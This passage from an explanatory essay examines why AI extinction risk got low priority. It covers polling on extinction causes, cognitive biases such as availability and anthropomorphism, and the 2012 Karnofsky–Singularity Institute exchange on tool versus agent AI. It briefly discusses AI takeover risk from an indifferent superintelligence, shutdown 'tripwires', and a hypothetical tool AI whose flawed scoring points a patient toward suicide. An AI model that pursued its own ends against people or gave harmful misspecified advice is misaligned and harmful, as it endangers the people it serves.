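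### How the form of the question changes the ranking

Pollsters can ask directly about extinction in at least four ways, and AI's position can depend on which they use, even if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose everyone in a country thinks nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, climate change 8 per cent, AI 6 per cent and everything else less. If pollsters ask each person to choose one cause, nobody chooses AI. If they ask for three, everyone does. If they ask for the probability of each cause, the answer for AI is 6 per cent. If they ask people to name causes in their own words, the result depends on how many think of AI.

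Real polls differ in a similar way. The table shows results from 2023 and 2024, most of them from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders. The British and American figures come from different populations, so the form of the question explains only some of the differences.

| Poll | What respondents had to do | Result for AI | Most common choice |
|---|---|---:|---|
| United States, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Choose the one likeliest cause of extinction from a list | 4% | Nuclear war, 42% |
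| Britain, 2023 (YouGov) | Choose up to three causes from a list | 17% | Nuclear war, 55% |
| Britain, summer 2024 (Rethink Priorities) | Name three causes in their own words | 9% | Climate change, 58% |
| United States, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Rate how likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% at least "moderately likely" | Not applicable |
| The same poll | Rate how likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% at least "moderately likely" | Not applicable |
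| United States, 2023 (YouGov) | Rate how likely AI is to cause extinction, with no time limit | 44% "very" or "somewhat" likely | Not applicable |

In the American poll of April 2023, the 2,444 respondents could choose only one threat as the likeliest cause of extinction. Only 4 per cent chose AI, which came last of the five specific threats on the list, behind asteroids and pandemics. But 22 per cent of the same population thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, so more than four-fifths of those people must have chosen another cause as the likeliest. The 4 per cent figure therefore does not measure how many Americans feared extinction by AI.

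YouGov's figure of 44 per cent is twice as high again, partly because its question had no time limit. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone in 2300 could answer "very likely" to YouGov and "not at all likely" to Rethink Priorities. The 44 per cent includes the 17 per cent who chose "very likely". This figure is separate from the 17 per cent in the British poll, where people picked up to three causes.

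When asked for probabilities, the public can look more alarmed than the specialists. In earlier American research by Rethink Priorities, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at about 15 per cent, three times the Oxford median of 2008, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent. People who give AI a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction can still rank it low if they think nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone.

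People may give a high estimate of the danger without thinking about it much. In April 2023, 72 per cent of Americans said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, but 70 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate it, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Expecting AI to do more harm than good overall was more closely linked to worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggested that people can imagine losing a job more easily than human extinction, and may feel more able to do something about job loss.

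### What people name without a list

In the 2024 British poll, 1,452 adults wrote down, without suggested answers, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Rethink Priorities estimated that 58 per cent of British adults would name climate change, 42 per cent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent pandemics and 25 per cent asteroids or other cosmic events. Nine per cent would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked a similar open question earlier, about 7 per cent of Americans and 11 per cent of Dutch people named AI.

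More people chose AI in YouGov's 2023 British poll, which gave them a list, than named it in the 2024 poll, which did not, even though most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes and nearly everyone in the 2024 poll named three. AI received roughly one in 12 of the choices with a list, but only about one in 33 without one. Climate change was named by more people without a list (58 per cent) than with one (38 per cent).

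Rethink Priorities offered two explanations for why people choose AI from a list of extinction threats more often than they name it unprompted. They may not think of it on their own but find it plausible once someone mentions it, or they may think of it and keep quiet for fear of looking silly. Rethink Priorities included a rough test of the second explanation in its 2023 American poll. Respondents estimated how many other Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people will attribute an embarrassing opinion to others more readily than admit to it. The median estimate was 13 per cent, while 9 per cent held the view themselves. The difference is small, and people may have guessed too high, so embarrassment probably explains little of the gap between prompted and unprompted answers.

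The limit of three answers also affected the results. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party whose manifesto did not raise concerns about AI, tended to be the most likely to name AI. They were also much less likely than other voters to name climate change, which left many of them with an answer free for something less obvious. In the American poll, which allowed only one choice, 6 per cent of Republicans and 3 per cent of Democrats picked AI. The reason may be the same, since far fewer Republicans than Democrats picked climate change. Neither result shows that voters on the right considered AI more dangerous than other voters did.

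The rankings also depend on the categories. Climate change came first in Britain in 2024 only because Rethink Priorities counted war and weapons of mass destruction separately. Combined, those two appeared in the answers of 75 per cent of people. Nanotechnology had no category of its own, although the researchers drew up their list after running a pilot study and looking at the answers. They would have counted "grey goo" under general technology or "other".

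These figures give a rough idea of how people would have answered an open question in 2008. Only about one person in 11 named AI in 2024, even though ChatGPT had made it familiar to nearly everyone, so the share in 2008 was presumably lower. It is unlikely that many people would have named nanotechnology either, since half of Americans had never heard of it and those who chose among its dangers in 2004 put runaway machines last. Both would probably have ranked far below nuclear war, but the evidence does not show which of the two would have ranked higher. If people had chosen from a list instead, AI might have ranked above nanotechnology, because people who had never heard of nanotechnology still knew what a robot was.

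The British poll was taken in the summer of 2024 and the American one in the months after ChatGPT's release. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that news coverage could still shift opinion substantially, so neither poll reliably shows how the public would rank AI in late 2026.

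## Psychological explanations for the low priority of AI risk

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that people sometimes asked him why, if a danger to all of humanity was real, so few others were doing anything about it. He drew his answer from experimental psychology in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, his second chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. People rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that give quick and mostly good answers but also cause predictable errors, called biases. He described about ten biases that might lead people to neglect global catastrophes of every kind. He, Bostrom and Hanson also suggested a few that might affect AI differently from other dangers.

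A bias could make a disaster seem less likely than it is, or make people care too little about how many it would kill. It could also stop people from acting even when they understood how likely and how serious the disaster was. A survey of probability estimates can detect only the first effect.

### Availability

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. For instance, more English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the opposite because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

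Judgements of danger show the same error. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. People also wrongly thought homicide was a more common cause of death than diabetes or stomach cancer. A year later, a study of two newspapers found that these errors closely matched how much the papers reported each cause of death.

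Nobody remembers a human extinction, so the availability heuristic should make one seem less likely. Experience of smaller disasters may not correct this. Yudkowsky cited research on flood plains, where people seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. When dams stopped the regular small floods, people took fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then did so much damage that average yearly damage rose. Someone in 2008 whose experience of AI was a spam filter that deleted the wrong email might similarly have treated that as the sort of harm AI could do.

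The availability heuristic would also lower concern about molecular nanotechnology, which nobody had built. Most people who had heard of nanotechnology knew it from sunscreen and stain-resistant clothing. Bostrom wrote that before the middle of the twentieth century humanity had faced no existential risk that it could do anything about. People therefore had little experience with such dangers from any technology. They did remember or had read about Hiroshima and the 1918 influenza, so availability is a reasonable explanation for why nuclear war and pandemics seemed more pressing than AI or nanotechnology.

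### Scope neglect

In an experiment published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000, and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds.

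Psychologists call this scope neglect. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues thought that people pictured a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and chose an amount based on how the image made them feel. Other researchers suggested that people pay for the satisfaction of having helped, or have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" whatever the question.

People neglect scale when human lives are at stake too. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Someone who responded to catastrophes in this way would worry only slightly more about a disaster that killed seven billion people than about one that killed seven million.

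Ignoring the size of a disaster would lower the priority of AI more than that of most other threats, because the case for working on AI depends so heavily on the risk of extinction. The 2008 Oxford participants thought AI and nanotechnology weapons were equally likely to cause extinction, but thought AI was much less likely to cause a million deaths. A person who considered only the chance of a terrible disaster would therefore rank nanotechnology well ahead of AI, and a natural pandemic ahead of both.

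The bird experiment may exaggerate how much scope neglect affects people who compare risks carefully, because each group saw only one number. The Oxford participants answered a separate question for each level of severity, so they could hardly miss the difference. Scope neglect better explains why newspaper readers took little interest in AI than why risk specialists did.

### Diffusion of responsibility

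In the 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley ran experiments on how people behave in an emergency when others are present. In one, smoke entered a room from under a door. People who were alone left to report it 75 per cent of the time. When three people who knew nothing about the experiment sat together, someone reported the smoke 38 per cent of the time. When a person sat with two of the researchers' helpers, who deliberately ignored the smoke, the person reported it 10 per cent of the time, even though the room became hazy. In another experiment, a student who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure got help 85 per cent of the time when there was one bystander and 31 per cent of the time when there were five.

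Part of the explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will deal with the problem. People also look at one another to find out whether there is a problem at all, and since each is trying to appear calm, they all conclude that nothing is wrong. Selfishness can't explain the smoke result, because the people who stayed in the room were in apparent danger themselves.

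Yudkowsky suggested that people who ask why nobody else is worried about a global catastrophe may be doing the same thing. A computer scientist in 2008 could see that no colleague was alarmed and carry on working. A chemist could do the same about molecular manufacturing, so this bias gives little reason to expect people to worry less about one risk than the other.

In the smoke-filled room experiments, the researchers' helpers had instructions to ignore the smoke, so their calm was not evidence about the danger. An academic who was calm about AI, however, might have read the arguments and found a mistake in them. The subjects of the experiments also had only minutes to decide, while academics had years to discuss superintelligence with each other. In some cases, they could reasonably take a colleague's lack of concern as evidence that the risk was low.

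### Hanson's bad guy bias

Hanson used "bad guy bias" to mean paying more attention to harm that someone intends than to harm from accidents or nature. A bomb that kills fifty people usually gets far more attention than fifty separate deaths on the road. Yudkowsky's AI disaster has no villain who intends the harm. He began his chapter on biases by suggesting that anyone who destroys the Earth will probably do it by mistake, since even reckless scientists and greedy companies need a world to live in.

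The bias would also lower concern about grey goo, which would be an accident, but not about an arms race or a terrorist with molecular weapons. It could therefore explain why someone worried more about nanotechnology than about AI. The 2004 American poll fits this pattern, since surveillance and an arms race both ranked well above runaway nanobots. But people may also have had good reasons for that order, because engineers can avoid runaway nanobots by designing machines that don't copy themselves, and no similar design choice would remove the threat from a hostile government.

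How this bias affects views of AI risk depends on what people imagine. They may lose interest if they picture a programming error, because there is nobody to blame. But if they picture a machine that hates humanity, they have a bad guy, and the same bias would make AI seem more threatening than an ordinary accident.

### Claims that sound absurd

People often reject a claim because it sounds absurd, without examining it. This is usually sensible, since nobody has time to check every design for a perpetual-motion machine. It is a mistake when a claim sounds absurd only because nothing like it has happened before. Yudkowsky gave the example of Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed using a fission chain reaction to build nuclear weapons. Fermi thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating, but he later built the first reactor.

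The story shows that an excellent physicist can make this mistake, but not how often people make it. Historians remember Fermi's answer because Szilard was right, and nobody collects the cases in which a physicist correctly dismissed an idea. If one absurd-sounding claim in a hundred is true, a person who dismisses all of them will be right 99 per cent of the time, but the one error could be disastrous if the true claim is a warning about extinction.

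Yudkowsky also noticed that people seemed to think about extinction differently from other deaths. Some who would never dream of hurting a child told him that perhaps the human species didn't deserve to survive. He suggested that the phrase "end of the world" made them think of myths and novels, where a sad ending is a matter of taste. He admitted that this was only an anecdote.

Some AI researchers treated the subject as silly. Bentley used almost that word in his answers to Kruel, and another researcher wanted to leave it to science-fiction writers. But self-copying machines that eat the biosphere sound at least as strange as a machine that outthinks people, so absurdity would lower concern about nanotechnology too. In a rough test in 2023, Rethink Priorities also found little sign that members of the public hid their fears to avoid looking foolish.

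### Anthropomorphism and the Uncomp experiment

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to nonhuman things. It is more relevant to AI than to nanotechnology, because people think of an AI as a mind and of a nanobot as a very small machine. *Social Cognition Unbound*, a review article in a psychology journal, attributes much of the variation in how strongly people anthropomorphize to three factors: how readily they think of what they know about humans, how much they want company, and how much they want to understand and predict their surroundings. A superintelligence would be hard to predict, and nobody has met one, so people have little besides their knowledge of each other to help them imagine it.

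Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter on AI, offered an evolutionary explanation. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so they could predict it fairly well by imagining themselves in its place. This method fails for a mind with a different origin. His example was the covers of old science-fiction magazines that showed a giant insect from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. The artist found her attractive and treated this as a fact about her that anyone, including an insect, would notice.

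The main experimental evidence he cited came from a study of religion. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) tested whether students think of God in everyday stories the way they describe God when asked directly. In a questionnaire, nearly all the students said that God could do several things at once and didn't need to be near something to see or hear it.

The students also listened to eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy trapped between rocks in a river prays for help. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but before long he pushes one of the rocks so that the boy can get free. The students then had to say whether certain pieces of information had been in the story. One was that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. This wasn't in the story, and a being who can do many things at once wouldn't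 need to finish one prayer before answering another. A student who remembered it had probably given God a human limit.

The students were right about 86.2 per cent of the basic facts in the stories, but only 38.8 per cent of the items about God. They would have got half of the God items right by guessing.

Another 15 students heard nearly the same stories with a computer called Uncomp in place of God. Barrett and Keil told them that the United Nations had built it and that the year was 4093. Pairs of tiny, stationary disks, one to sense and one to act, covered every square centimetre of the Earth. Uncomp had no central processor, so it was in no particular place, and it could do many things at once. The students heard this description twice, and only one made a mistake when quizzed on it.

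The students tested on Uncomp did much the same as those who had heard about God. They were right about 81.5 per cent of the basic facts but only 49.1 per cent of the items about Uncomp. Some remembered Uncomp moving from place to place, although they had just answered a question about this correctly. After adjusting for how well each student remembered the basic facts, the average score was 59.9 per cent for Uncomp and 45.1 per cent for God, so the students treated the computer as somewhat less human than God. Yudkowsky concluded that even people who consciously believe that an AI is unlike a human still picture it as if it were one.

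This conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. Barrett and Keil tested whether students gave Uncomp human limits, such as being in one place or attending to one thing at a time, but not whether they gave it human motives, which matter most for AI risk. They could hardly have tested for motives with this description, which said that the United Nations had built Uncomp to keep the peace and do good, and had given it programs for ethics and emotions. A student who expected Uncomp to be kind would have been following the description.

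The effect also depended on how the students did the task. In a second study, 81 students had the printed stories in front of them and unlimited time. One group read about three invented beings, Mog, Beebo and Swek, and could look back at a description of their powers. This group's adjusted score was 92.5 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for students who read the same stories about God and 46.1 per cent for those who read about Superman. People can avoid most of these errors about an unfamiliar being if they have a clear description and time to use it. An AI researcher who had studied the subject for years was closer to that situation than someone who read about it in a newspaper.

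### Whether the stories caused the errors

Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, argued that the wording of the stories prompted many of the mistakes. The story about the boy says that "though" God was answering another prayer, God responded "before long". These words make sense only if the other prayer might have delayed the response, which implies that God has one location or can do only one thing at a time. Any competent reader would draw the same conclusion as the students. Westh suggested repeating the experiment without such hints, and expected the errors to become less common but not to disappear.

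All of Barrett and Keil's statements about God's limits were false, so students who tended to say yes when unsure would have done badly on them. To check whether the yes-or-no questions caused the errors, Barrett and Keil asked 13 other students to retell four of the stories in their own words. Half of the 52 retellings added human limits that were not in the original. For example, some students wrote that God could no longer hear two birds singing because a jet had landed nearby. The yes-or-no questions were therefore not the only cause of the errors, but the students were still retelling stories that contained the hints.

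If Westh is right, the Uncomp result reflects how people tell stories more than a fixed habit of mind. The result would still matter for AI, because most people hear about AI through stories. A journalist who writes that a program "wanted" to win, or a screenwriter who gives it a face, gives the audience the same sort of hints.

### Kind machines and vengeful machines

People who predict an AI's behavior by imagining themselves in its place are relying on human feelings that the AI may not have. They can also reach opposite conclusions. They may expect the AI to be grateful and kind if they imagine that people had created, taught and trusted them, or to want revenge if they imagine that people had locked them up and given them orders all day.

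Yudkowsky used Agent Smith from the film *The Matrix* to show how easily human emotions enter a story. Smith is supposed to be an artificial intelligence, and at first he is calm and emotionless. Later, while interrogating a human prisoner, he says how much humanity disgusts him, and his face shows the universal human expression of disgust.

Expecting AI to be kind would directly lower concern about it. Bentley, for example, thought that any truly intelligent computer would be friendly. Expecting AI to seek revenge should raise concern, but it can also lower it indirectly. A critic may notice that a computer has no reason to resent anyone and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. That critic has ruled out the vengeful machine of films but has not addressed the argument about a machine that is indifferent to people and uses their resources for something else.

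Pointing out the mistake may not correct it. In Yudkowsky's example, the magazine artist replies that the giant insect would soon notice that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell and change its tastes to match. The artist still hasn't explained why an insect that likes shells would want to change. Someone who argues that a superintelligence would be clever enough to see that it ought to be kind may be making the same mistake. Some reasons for expecting an AI to resemble people don't involve this mistake. If engineers train a system on human writing, that training provides a physical explanation for why it might pick up human habits, and critics have to address that explanation on its merits.

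People can also make the opposite error of treating an AI as a simple machine, such as a runaway lawnmower, or one that merely misunderstands its instructions. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this "mechanomorphism". It describes the likely danger as a new kind of entity that is indifferent to humanity and kills people as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. People who expect something like a runaway lawnmower would also be less concerned, since a lawnmower doesn't plan ahead and its owner can usually switch it off.

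### Good stories and *The Terminator*

Bostrom proposed that people judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, so futures that make good stories seem more probable than they are. He called this the good-story bias. A film in which everyone dies without warning would be dull because the audience would have nobody left to follow. A superintelligence far ahead of its opponents might leave them no chance to fight, so screenwriters give the machines robot armies that brave people can defeat. Viewers may then expect a long war with a good chance of winning. A grey goo accident that was over in days would make an equally poor story, so the bias could lower concern about both superintelligence and grey goo.

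The good-story bias was a hypothesis, but experiments on anchoring offer it some indirect support. Amos Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who saw 10 gave a median answer of 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 gave 45 per cent, although both groups knew the wheel had nothing to do with the question. In another experiment, people considered either the year 1215 or 1992 before guessing when Einstein first visited the United States. These impossible or unlikely dates affected their guesses as much as plausible ones did.

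Yudkowsky reasoned that if a number on a wheel can change an estimate, a whole film should change it more, even if the audience knows that the film is fiction. He complained that many journalists who wrote about AI cited the *Terminator* films as though they were documentaries. They seemed to recall the plot as something that had happened once and might happen again, even though they didn't think it was true. His guess about the effect of films is plausible, but the experiments only measured how a number affected a numerical estimate made a few moments later. They don't show how a film affects someone's opinion of AI over several years.

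Detail also makes a story more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to visit Bangkok how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. Students offered $17.19 on average to insure only the flight home, but $7.44 to insure the whole trip, which included that flight. A particular flight is easier to picture than a trip. By the same reasoning, a film about a computer launching nuclear missiles on a certain day could frighten people more than the general statement that an AI might have bad goals, even though that statement covers the film's scenario and every other case.

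*The Terminator* could have made the danger from AI familiar, because nearly everyone could picture a machine that turns on its makers. It could also have made the danger seem fictional, because anyone who raised it reminded listeners of a film. The same person might have both reactions, telling a pollster that killer machines are fairly likely but still finding it ridiculous for a government to spend money to guard against them.

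Some philosophers think that fiction has made people worry too much about superintelligent AI. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) accept that superintelligent machines are possible and ask how much people should worry about them. They take the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, the personal quality that makes certain leaders seem extraordinary, and extend it to events. Their main example of a charismatic threat is Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. In *The Big Problem with Charismatic Extinction Threats*, a summary of a talk, Agar added that people have only a "finite pool of worry", a phrase he took from the psychologist Elke Weber. He thought people can worry too much about superintelligence even if it is possible and perhaps imminent, just as someone can worry too much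 about cancer.

Charisma explains attitudes to AI risk in the years after ChatGPT, which prompted Agar's talk, better than it explains attitudes in the 2000s. Skynet had been famous since *The Terminator* came out in 1984, yet in 2008 very few people were working on the danger from AI. Perhaps a charismatic threat gets attention only when the technology seems near. Agar's other claim, that worrying about AI leaves people with too little worry for other dangers, is easier to test. Researchers could show one group a vivid story about Skynet and another a neutral story, then ask both how worried they are about pandemics and nuclear war. If people have a limited amount of worry, the first group should be less worried.

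There were fewer famous stories about nanotechnology than about AI, and Flagg's 2005 review found no evidence that the nanotechnology stories had influenced the public. The public should have ranked AI above nanotechnology if films raise concern about a danger, or below it if films make the danger look ridiculous.

### Whether the biases explain the ranking

A bias that affects AI and nanotechnology equally cannot explain why one ranks above the other. Suppose that, without any bias, someone would give AI 20 points of concern, nuclear war 12 and nanotechnology 10. If a bias against unprecedented dangers halves the scores for AI and nanotechnology, AI falls to 10, below nuclear war but still above nanotechnology, which falls to 5. Availability, absurdity and diffusion of responsibility could lower AI in this way against older threats, but they do little to explain its rank against other imagined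 technologies.

A psychological explanation is also needed only if people ranked AI below nanotechnology, and it is unclear that they did. The Oxford participants did not rank AI below nanotechnology as a cause of extinction, and Less Wrong readers ranked it well above. There are no comparable figures for the general public of the 2000s.

Asteroids are a test case for the biases that concern extinction in general. Nobody has ever seen an asteroid kill a large part of humanity, and the number of deaths would be as hard to imagine as with AI. By 2008, however, astronomers had found most of the dangerous ones, and in the British poll of 2024 many more people named asteroids than AI as a likely cause of extinction. A lack of precedent and a huge death toll are therefore not enough to make people neglect a danger. Asteroids have left craters that people can visit, and astronomers can calculate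 how often they strike. This suggests that better evidence can overcome these biases, or that weak evidence was part of the reason AI had a low priority.

The affect heuristic is one of the few biases that predict a difference between AI and nanotechnology. People often judge a technology by a general feeling that it is good or bad. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found in 2000 that people who learned about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power judged its risks to be lower, although they had been told nothing about its risks. The effect was much stronger when people had to answer quickly.

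Yudkowsky thought this bias had affected him. When he first considered future technologies, he expected more benefit from nanotechnology than from biotechnology, and worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology. He expected the greatest benefits from AI and didn't worry about it at all. After studying the subject in detail, he still ranked the benefits in the same order, but the order of his worries had reversed. This is one man's memory of his own opinions, but it is a rare case of someone using a known bias to explain his views of these particular technologies. The bias would explain why an enthusiast for AI worried less about it than about nanotechnology. It doesn't fit many readers of Less Wrong, who hoped for a great deal from AI and also feared it, but they had read far more about the danger than most enthusiasts had.

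Other biases could have made people worry too much. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all be true. If the four premises of the friendly AI argument are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent. A reader who found every premise convincing might come away much more certain than that. The same error affects people who dismiss the danger. Someone who says that AI is safe because progress will be slow, governments will regulate it and engineers will notice any problem in time may need all three claims to be true.

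The forum post *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* describes another error that would inflate concern, which is that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them. Marx expected the ruling classes to let a bloody revolution happen, and some forecasters expected the same passivity about the Year 2000 computer problem. The error would apply to nanotechnology as much as to AI. A prediction that nobody will bother to make AI safe could be wrong for this reason, though people would have less chance to react to a disaster that came without warning.

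There are so many biases to choose from that anyone can explain any level of concern about AI after the fact. For example, availability could explain why the public ignores AI, while *The Terminator* could explain why the public fears it. Yudkowsky warned that people who learn about biases may use them only against their opponents, which makes them slower to change their own minds. He thought that a critic should show that someone has the facts wrong before offering a psychological explanation. For instance, a person has to study astronomy and the historical record, rather than psychology, to learn how often asteroids strike the Earth.

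Almost all the experiments in his chapter concerned birds, floods, insurance and similar subjects. They show that people make these errors in general, but not that the errors caused anyone's opinion of AI. He acknowledged that in 2008 no one had yet done experimental research on the psychology of existential risk, and said someone should. A direct test would have to change one suspected cause at a time and measure the effect on opinions about AI and nanotechnology. To test scope neglect, for example, researchers could randomly assign people to be told that a faulty AI might kill a million people, a billion people or everyone, then ask how much they would pay to prevent it.

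Later polls offer a little indirect evidence. Americans in Rethink Priorities' polls put the chance of extinction from AI fairly high but worried little about AI in their daily lives. The availability and absurdity heuristics cannot easily explain this, because they should have lowered the estimate as well. Scope neglect and diffusion of responsibility fit better, since a person affected by them could believe in the danger and still do nothing. But the respondents may not have meant their estimates seriously, and they answered more than ten years after the late 2000s.

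People who worried about AI could make the same errors as people who did not. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once estimated a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By 2008 he regarded this estimate as "complete gibberish" and could not say where he had got the numbers.

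## Explanations from evidence, reputation and institutions

Someone who gave AI risk a low priority in 2008 may have looked at the evidence without bias and found very little. Or they may have ignored a good argument because of who was making it, or because no employer paid anyone to study it. These explanations differ on what should have raised concern later, so the years since 2012 offer a partial test.

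### The case that low priority was reasonable

The AI programs of 2008 each did one narrow job, such as filtering spam or playing chess, and none had the general ability that Yudkowsky's argument was about. Researchers could not say whether human-level AI was 20 years away or 200. Yudkowsky himself had found "no existing major works to cite" as of January 2006. The argument had four premises, no measurements and almost no academic literature to support it, so readers had fair grounds for setting it aside.

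The lack of literature, though, could mean either that scholars examined the idea and found nothing worth publishing or that they never examined it. If they never examined it, the lack of papers isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the danger of AI seriously but did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He thought that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject (GiveWell, 2010).

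He then spent two years looking into it. When Karnofsky (2011) asked the institute's staff to describe everything they were doing, the first project they listed was a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. In a published exchange, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, discussed what useful safety research might look like (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew when anyone would need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

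### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections to the institute's case. He began by imagining that the institute had built an AI far more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that its goals were friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched the AI on. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts with decades of practice still publish security proofs that contain mistakes or use the wrong definition of security. He added that even an AI with the right goals might have a faulty picture of the world. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

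Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but does not drive the car. He called a program that carries out its highest-scoring action an agent. He thought almost all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool would be far safer than an agent and could help people design a safe agent later. He also thought Omohundro had not shown that an advanced AI would have goals, because Omohundro's definition of AI already included having them.

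Karnofsky's third objection was to the idea of a sudden jump to general intelligence. He argued that specialised programs were already overtaking people in one field after another, and might change the world so much that any theory of friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a better than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

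Karnofsky estimated that there was at most a 10 per cent chance that the distinction mattered, and at most a 10 per cent chance that a carefully designed friendly AI would then turn out well. The chance of both was therefore at most 1 per cent, so the institute's plan was unlikely to make a difference. Some supporters answered that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. Karnofsky regarded this as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly doesn't exist. He noted that Yudkowsky rejected the argument too. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he had met relied mainly on this argument.

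He also listed the more familiar doubts that AI might be too distant to matter yet, might be less powerful than the institute expected, or might prefer negotiating with people to attacking them. But he wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only objections. His critique is therefore weak support for the view that AI risk itself deserved little attention, because he was mainly arguing that the institute's remedy would not work and might make things worse.

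Some of his evidence was about the organisation. Its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and Kurzweil, did not seem to agree with its specific claims. In 2009 a thief had taken $118,803 from the organisation, about 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

Waiting to fund research can be a good choice even for a donor who expects AI fairly soon. Suppose the donor's money grows by 5 per cent a year for 20 years, to about 2.7 times the original sum, and each dollar of research is ten times as useful once advanced systems exist to study. Waiting then achieves more unless the chance that a dangerous AI arrives first is at least 96 per cent. If research is equally useful at both dates, the threshold falls to about 62 per cent. But some research takes decades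 because each result depends on the one before, and more money later cannot make up for a late start.

### The institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

In reply to the objection about tools, Yudkowsky argued that users would often have to take a very intelligent tool's advice on trust. If it recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, nobody could check by hand how the resulting protein would fold. He also borrowed a reader's example to show that a tool's designers could get its scoring wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that death is certain and close. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky thought tool designers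 would need the same expertise as designers of friendly agents. He added that much software already acted without asking anyone, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares.

Muehlhauser pointed out that agents would be tempting to build because they would be powerful. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He also restated the case for AI risk without assuming a sudden jump in capability. He said machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people wanted, and research to improve the odds of a good outcome might take a long time.

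In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, a reader objected that Muehlhauser had treated managing AI risk and building a friendly AI as the same thing, although governments might ban dangerous research instead. Muehlhauser answered that nuclear weapons need rare materials and heavy equipment, which inspectors can track, but AI research needs only a few computers. His answer is much less convincing now, because the most capable systems depend on enormous data centres that would be hard to hide.

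Another reader in the discussion thought that extraordinary claims required extraordinary evidence. Someone replied that a claim with large consequences isn't necessarily improbable. Global warming has large consequences, but ordinary physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat. The reply is a good defence of the claim that AI might be dangerous, but the reader had been questioning whether this institute was exceptionally good at turning money into safety. Karnofsky made a similar point in the same discussion, saying that the broader the institute's mission was, the more impressive its team had to be.

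Muehlhauser was right about the incentives. Companies first released chatbots that mostly answered questions, then let similar systems run programs and use websites on their own. Karnofsky was right about the value of feedback, because safety researchers now learn a great deal from experiments on working systems, which they could not do in 2012.

### AI's damaged reputation

Researchers also had professional reasons to avoid the subject. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. After such predictions failed, governments cut funding, and many researchers learned to describe their work as something more modest than building a mind. Anyone who warned about superintelligence had to claim that human-level AI was possible, which was the claim that had embarrassed the field.

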